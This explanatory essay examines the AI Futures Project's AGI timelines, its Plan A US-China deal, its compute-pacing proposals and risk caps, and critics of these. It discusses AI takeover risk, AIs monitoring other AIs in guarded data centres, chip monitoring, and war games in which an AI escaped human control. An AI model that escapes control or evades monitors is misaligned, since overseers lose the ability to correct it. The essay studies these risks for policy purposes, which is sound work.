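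Kokotajlo's argument applies to a delay in which AI stalls until someone invents a new approach, while Forethought's applies to one in which AI keeps improving along existing lines but with more effort. Forethought's argument better fits a forecast based on current trends, and it is consistent with AI 2027, where takeoff is both early and fast.

Two opposing views can both favor working on the worlds where AGI comes early. Kokotajlo thought these worlds would give more warning and so be easier to save. He illustrated this with a 1% chance of success without warning shots and a 10% chance with them. On those numbers, work on the worlds with warnings probably does more good. Forethought thinks early worlds are more dangerous, which leaves more risk to remove. But high risk doesn't by itself mean that work on it will do more good, because a danger can be so great that nobody can do much about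 it.

### When the better choice flips

Suppose a researcher must choose between two plans. One cuts takeover risk by 1.5 percentage points if AGI comes early and does nothing if it comes later. The other cuts the risk by 1 point if AGI comes later and does nothing if it comes early, but the future it protects is worth 1.4 times as much. If p is the probability of early arrival, the plans are worth:

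early plan = p × 1.5

later plan = (1 − p) × 1 × 1.4

They are equal when p = 1.4 / 2.9, or about 48%.

| Chance of early arrival | Value of early plan | Value of later plan | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 1.12 | Later |
| 35% | 0.53 | 0.91 | Later |
| 48% | 0.72 | 0.73 | About equal |
| 53% | 0.80 | 0.66 | Early |
| 70% | 1.05 | 0.42 | Early |

The invented forecast used earlier to explain medians has a median of 2030 and gives AGI a 53% chance of arriving early, meaning by the end of 2030. If every date in it moves two years later, the median becomes 2032, the chance of early arrival falls to 35%, and the other plan becomes the better one. Kokotajlo's own dates moved at least two years later after April 2025 and then earlier again. A researcher who followed such changes closely might have switched plans twice in under two years.

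Switching that often would usually be a mistake. Near the break-even point, the wrong plan is only slightly worse (at 53%, it does about 17% less good), and changing fields can easily reduce the good someone does by more than that. People near that point are better off choosing the work they are good at, and a community of researchers can pursue both plans at once.

The example also assumes that each plan is useless if its date is wrong. Much short-timelines work would still help later. For example, a method for monitoring AI agents would still be useful after 2030. If the early plan also cut risk by half a point in the later world, the break-even probability would fall to about 32%. The early plan would then still be better at 35%, so the two-year move would not change the choice of plan. Whether early work keeps its value can therefore matter more than the exact median.

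Early work can also do damage if AGI comes later. Suppose a failed public forecast discredits safety researchers and so raises takeover risk in the later world by 0.2 percentage points. The break-even probability is then about 53%.

### Named years and lost credibility

The AI Futures Project risks that damage because its best-known work, "AI 2027", has a year in its title. In January 2026, after the group released its new forecasting model, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror published similar stories.

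The AI Futures Project replied that the Guardian, Inc and the Mirror had wrongly implied that its members were once confident about 2027. Several papers had also mistaken the default forecast on the group's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. The group admitted it had not displayed its old medians very prominently. It changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

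The newspapers made the errors, but the title *AI 2027* made them easier to make. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord observes that academics may mean a named year as a median, while most people hear it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. In Kokotajlo's forecast as of early 2026, 2028 was the most likely year for AGI, but the chance of AGI by then was only 27%, and the central 80% of the forecast ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord thinks a smart policymaker would take this to mean that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will come.

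Ord concedes that this summary leaves out some information. The omission that matters most for urgent planning is the forecast's 28% chance of AGI within the current presidential term, which is enough to justify preparation. Naming a year probably helped AI 2027 reach people who would never have studied a probability curve. But Kokotajlo has become more open to criticism since he began to favor 2027 for full automation of AI research, because if the year passes without it, critics can cite a forecast he actually made.

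### Work that takes years to pay off

Ord also worries that people who already take AI risk seriously neglect slow work, such as founding a research field, finishing a PhD or climbing the ranks of a government department. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord sees roughly a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

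Kokotajlo could accept this reasoning and still reach a different answer, because his January 2026 median for AGI was about five years away. On that timeline, the book would lose about half its value instead of a fifth. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, although he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months, according to a summary of an August 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

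One reply to Ord is that work for early arrival is more urgent because work for later arrival can wait. This is true of many research projects but not of work whose benefits compound, such as recruiting. Forethought notes that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and donors in AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Over eight years, that growth multiplies resources by between two and six, and postponing recruiting permanently loses some of it. The gain is smaller than that multiple, because governments and other funders would probably enter the field during those years and make each extra researcher less valuable.

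Ord also thinks governments and universities do far too little to prepare for AGI arriving early. His complaint that slow work is neglected applies to the small community that is already worried, and he isn't certain that even this community has the balance wrong.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree that people should plan around a sudden takeoff. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt inventions slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They want policies that make society resilient to many kinds of failure. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligence is imminent, particularly limits on who may have advanced AI, because those limits could concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

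Slow adoption by hospitals and banks wouldn't prevent an AI company from using its models for its own research, which is where the takeoff in AI 2027 happens. The comparison with electricity therefore counts more against forecasts of rapid economic change than against Kokotajlo's central worry. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power and that people can keep control of very capable systems. If they are right, there is less takeover risk to reduce, whenever AGI arrives. Their warning about drastic measures is also a reason to prefer preparations that do little harm if AGI takes decades.

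### Kokotajlo and Erdil

In 2023, Ege Erdil's median forecast for AGI was ten times as far away as Kokotajlo's. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind. In the discussion that Patel published on November 27, 2026, he gave a 10–20% chance that, within three years, better software alone will set off a takeoff fast enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Using the numbers in the worked example, Erdil should plan for later arrival and Kokotajlo for early arrival.

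They also differ over whether to pause AI development now. Erdil thinks it is too early, and Patel published the episode under the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Four days later, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time for negotiations with China.

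Different estimates of the probability of takeoff explain some of this disagreement. A pause that begins before the public sees a reason for it may collapse and leave people less willing to try again, but waiting for public agreement may delay it until after companies have automated their research. If the chance of takeoff within three years is 10–20%, waiting another year looks fairly safe, but if it is over 50%, waiting could easily forfeit the chance to pause in time. They also disagreed about how well AI systems that far outnumber and outthink people would treat them, and about how much comfort to take from the mostly pleasant behavior of current models. Someone who expects good treatment by default has less reason to accept the drawbacks of a pause, whatever the probability of takeoff.

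Patel had expected a debate but found that they agreed on much of what to do. Both thought their probabilities were not hugely different, and that on either estimate the world needs a sensible plan and doesn't have one. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty.

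## What do Kokotajlo and his colleagues want done, and could it be done in time?

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote in AI 2027 that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". Its "slowdown" ending, in which an American company pauses briefly before racing China again, is easy to mistake for a recommendation. In 2025, Kokotajlo told the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that this ending was "an incredibly terrifying path for humanity to follow" and that the people in it were lucky. He added that a significant number of AI company employees were working toward something like that path.

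Before AI 2027, Kokotajlo's policy advice was mostly about openness. In October 2024 he wrote an article in Time magazine with Dean Ball, a policy analyst skeptical of heavy AI regulation. They proposed that leading AI companies tell the public when a model in development reaches a major new capability, publish the goals and rules they train models to follow, publish their arguments that the models are safe, and protect whistleblowers.

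The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* (2025) described a world that would be ready for AGI. In that world, companies publish safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a system won't cause a catastrophe, and stop developing better AI if the arguments are too weak. They log every request to their models, including the chief executive's, to prevent a coup. The United States and China use inspectors and devices on chips to enforce a joint slowdown. The post urged readers to act "with urgency but not certainty" and to avoid extreme, uncooperative actions, but left detailed advice for governments to the group's next project.

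*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh on the group's blog, was more specific. It proposed a joint committee of Congress that could subpoena company leaders, a registry of AI chips, and equipment that would limit a data center to running approved models. Most of the group's staff tentatively agreed.

### Plans A to D

The group labels strategies by letter. The versions below come from Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in late July 2026.

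| Plan | Who cooperates | Time it buys |
|---|---|---|
| D: race | Nobody. Companies automate their research as fast as they can. | None |
| C: burn the lead | The US government and its companies. Rules stay light enough to keep the country ahead of China. | A few months |
| B: burn the lead and fight | As in C, while the US also sabotages or otherwise holds back Chinese AI. | A few months, plus any delay it inflicts on China |
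| A: a verified deal | The US and China, then most other major countries | About ten years |
| S: shut it all down | The same countries, through a ban | As long as the ban holds |

Marsh had used B and C differently, with B for a race led by the American government and C for one led by companies. In the group's short scenarios for B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because the United States won't let China check American compliance.

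### What happens in Plan A

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a world where superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but governments delay it to 2040. In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the next president negotiates with China. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the story's main convention is that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they plausibly would.

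The plan has four principles, and the first is to buy time. Both countries would forbid AI companies to let AI improve itself at explosive speed. They would set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together until the mid-2030s, when they would stop at roughly the level of top human experts. Billions of AIs at that level would then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, inside guarded data centers where other AIs watch them. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade. If the AIs haven't solved it by 2040, the pause would continue.

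Life during the pause would still change quickly. In the scenario, countries limit themselves to doubling their economies once a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. A "citizens' dividend" replaces lost wages.

The second principle is total research transparency. Companies would publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centers, but keep conversations with customers private. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights". He prefers this to monthly visits by government auditors, because a company could do a lot between visits and a few officials might not recognize dangerous work. If the logs were public, rival companies and foreign governments would be watching too.

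The third principle, spreading AI widely, should mostly follow from the first two. Once the leading companies slow down and publish their methods, companies in other countries can catch up, so no single company or president controls all the expert AIs. The fourth principle is to keep progress reversible, so that if the deal collapsed, the world would be no closer to superintelligence than before.

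### Checking compliance

The plan assumes that the two governments will cheat if they can. It depends on rapid AI progress requiring enormous data centers, which are hard to hide. The two countries would jointly control where factories send new AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move nearly all of them to sites that the other side can inspect. Alexander reports that the group estimates the countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Monitoring equipment would show what the chips were doing, and auditors would check it for tampering. According to 80,000 Hours, the first hardware would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center.

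Chip smuggling makes this harder. If the Chinese government doesn't know where its own chips are, it can't prove that it has no secret project, even if it sincerely wants a deal. Kokotajlo therefore wants the US to either enforce its export controls on chips properly or repeal them.

The group estimates that China would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion with the missing 1.5% of chips, for example in a secret data center beneath a hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo adds that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, today's companies could do it within months, so people who fear secret projects should be more afraid of an open race. This is a good argument for preferring a deal to a race, but weaker evidence that the deal would stay safe for ten years, because a secret project could also use everything that open projects publish.

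### Why new data centers must be destroyable

A deal that only slowed research would create its own danger, because chips would keep accumulating. Suppose companies are a year away from superintelligence when they stop in 2029, and the deal collapses in 2033. Kokotajlo thinks they might then need only a month, because they would have so much more compute. He therefore wants each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centers, an arrangement the group calls mutually assured compute destruction.

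He suggests two methods and would use both. Chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. Each country could also build its new data centers abroad, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, for example. If the deal broke down, the rival could seize these data centers without firing missiles at the other country's territory, though the owners would presumably wreck the chips first.

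Critics doubt that this would keep the peace. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) argues that valuable, exposed data centers invite seizure, sabotage or a hasty strike during a false alarm. Another essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), notes that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts would have to argue over whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country whose economy depended less on AI might also start the destruction just to gain an advantage. The researcher Tom Davidson worries, conversely, that a country might leave a violation unpunished to protect its own economy.

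Kokotajlo replies to Davidson that destruction should be painful enough to remain a last resort, but available to a country about to lose all its power. That is a reasonable answer. Public research logs would also prevent some false alarms, though they wouldn't settle disagreements about which research is dangerous.

### A global regulator?

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and the others can see what those companies are doing, but there is no single world regulator. In practice, though, a powerful country could block research elsewhere. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe and American ones don't, so the two presidents threaten each other until both ban it. In general, the scenario has practices banned everywhere if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider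 them unsafe.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* treats the missing rules as the larger problem. International agreements normally include a procedure for settling disputes, and neither government is likely to expose its economy to destruction without one. A member of the AI 2040 team replied that they had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better design, and thought even this loose arrangement was better than a race. That may be true, but it gives a government little reason to sign.

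The essay also objects that governments could monitor nearly all use of AI, in an economy that runs on AI. The plan limits the compute available for services that keep no record of what users ask, and bans more advanced models that people could run on their own machines. The team member answered that the plan would still work without that ban and with far more private use, and that surveillance would be worse in Plans B, C and D.

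China might not want the deal. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe their position will improve with time. He expects them to reconsider if they see they can't catch up. If they do catch up, he thinks the United States will have more reason to want a deal.

The group puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. By these estimates, the chance that the plan is adopted and avoids catastrophe is only 4–17%. Axios listed a gridlocked Congress and tensions with China among the obstacles. Kokotajlo answered that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen.

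### Domestic rules first

Within three weeks of publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo said he would change the order of its steps. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China. Kokotajlo agreed that the scenario conceded too much by assuming Americans would regulate AI only if China did, when much of the public already wanted regulation. He would now start with American rules, invite China to match them, and seek a formal deal if China raced ahead.

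More than 1,300 AI company employees had helped start this discussion in July 2026 by signing an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down but did not request an immediate slowdown. The think tank IFP found that the letter gave no specific justification for three claims: that companies are close to automating AI research, that this is dangerous, and that the option to pace would help. IFP still thought the dangers plausible enough to prepare for. It proposed 23 steps, including at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing center, and would shift resources away from risky research only after that research crossed a threshold set in advance.

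The group's own answer came in August. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), written in about a week, sets out four tentative options:

| Option | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to serve customers. | They could stockpile training data for later. |
| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to published safety research. | Most of the extra time comes early in takeoff, when it is worth less. |
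| Older models only | Companies may use AI for AI research only if its training ended at least nine months ago. | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research. |
| Cap on risk | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government sets a limit. | The estimates are subjective. |

The group would start with the pause and move toward the risk cap, using either the compute shares or the nine-month rule in between.

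Publication makes the 25% share enforceable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable, since many projects do both. But a company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and give the results to its competitors. The group would start at 5% and raise the share once the rules worked, because full publication might expose trade secrets and discourage useful experiments.

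The nine-month rule has a different attraction, which is that it holds companies back a great deal only if AI improves explosively. If AI improves slowly, nine-month-old models are nearly as good as new ones, so people who doubt that a takeoff is coming have less reason to oppose the rule.

### How safe is 1% a month?

The group illustrates the risk cap with three companies. At full speed, they would take 18 months to get from automated coding to AGI, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap is meant to reduce that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, which the group translates into roughly 1% a month for each company. Over 17 months, the chance of no takeover is:

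(1 − 0.01)^(3 × 17) = 0.99^51 ≈ 60%

The arithmetic is right for a takeoff of about that length. But the cap is also supposed to slow the takeoff, and every added month adds risk. If it added a year, the same monthly limit would allow a much higher total:

| Length of takeoff | Monthly risk per company | Chance of no takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 17 months | 1% | 60% |
| 30 months | 1% | 40% |
| 30 months | 0.57% | 60% |

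A government would therefore need to limit the total risk, or lower the monthly cap as the takeoff grew longer. The group acknowledges that even 1% is enormous. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Nobody can yet measure such risks reliably. For example, the group says METR's existing risk report on AI companies contains no numerical estimates. Companies would press assessors for low numbers, a government could pressure assessors to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove bias. The group would average several assessors' estimates, but admits that a poorly run system could displace simpler rules. It considers fixed compute shares harder to abuse because they apply equally to every company and cheating is easier to prove. Kokotajlo also wants a congressional committee or something like the Supreme Court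 to check the president's power over AI.

### The Senate requests

On September 30, Kokotajlo asked senators to seek much more transparency from AI companies and less compute for the race to automate AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic were each using around half their compute for AI research and development, and he suggested reducing that to a figure such as 10%. The size of the cut is evidently less settled than the need for one, since in July he had suggested 20%, guessing that this would slow progress by 25–50%, and the August proposal leaves 5%.

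He also suggested testing whether companies are really pacing themselves by checking for a visible slowdown in their progress toward automating research.

The standard objection to a pause is that China would win. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Chinese companies learn from American methods and train their models on the outputs of American ones, so a pause would slow them too. Racing ahead with poor security might let China steal better models. If China got close, the United States could speed up again. These are good reasons to think the United States could keep its lead through a short pause, but they don't support a long one. The estimate of a year could also be too high if Chinese researchers found their own way forward.

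Legal authority is another difficulty. The group says that the government could impose a pause with little preparation, but that Congress may need to approve some of the group's proposals, as well as any agency with the power to compel audits. It thinks state governments or agreements among companies could enforce some of the rules instead. Voluntary agreements would avoid waiting for Congress, but any company could abandon them.

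### Is there enough time?

By November 2026 the group thought that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers in 2027. Against that date, the measures look like this:

| Measure | What it needs | Ready before 2027 ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary US pause | A government decision and little else | Yes |
| Limit on compute for AI research | Basic checks on data centers, which Kokotajlo thinks could start almost at once | Yes, if the government has the authority |
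| Published safety research | Trials at about 5%, then a gradual increase | Probably only at a low share |
| Nine-month rule | Auditors with deep access and some practice | Possibly |
| Risk cap | Trusted assessors and a tested method | Doubtful |
| Monitoring for a US-China deal | One to two years of development, by Alexander's account | Only at the fast end |
| Wider international agreement | A year or two to bring in other countries | Probably not |

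Plan A's timeline is too slow for these forecasts. In the scenario, AI companies still haven't automated coding in 2028, and the president who makes the deal is elected that November. If companies automate AI research in 2027, that president will take office more than a year too late.

This is the most practical argument for starting with a domestic pause. If a pause began in early 2027, China might not catch up until early 2028. Monitoring equipment would be ready between December 2027 and December 2028 if full-scale work began now, so the pause would last long enough only if the equipment were ready in the first few months of that range. In August the group was still divided over whether to start aggressive pacing immediately, though everyone supported trials. By December it wanted a pause as soon as possible.

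The two countries could also make a deal without the new equipment by switching off most of their AI chips and letting inspectors confirm that the chips were cold. A shutdown would be quick to check but very expensive. Players have agreed to such shutdowns in a fair number of the roughly 100 war games the group has run, usually after an AI had already escaped human control.
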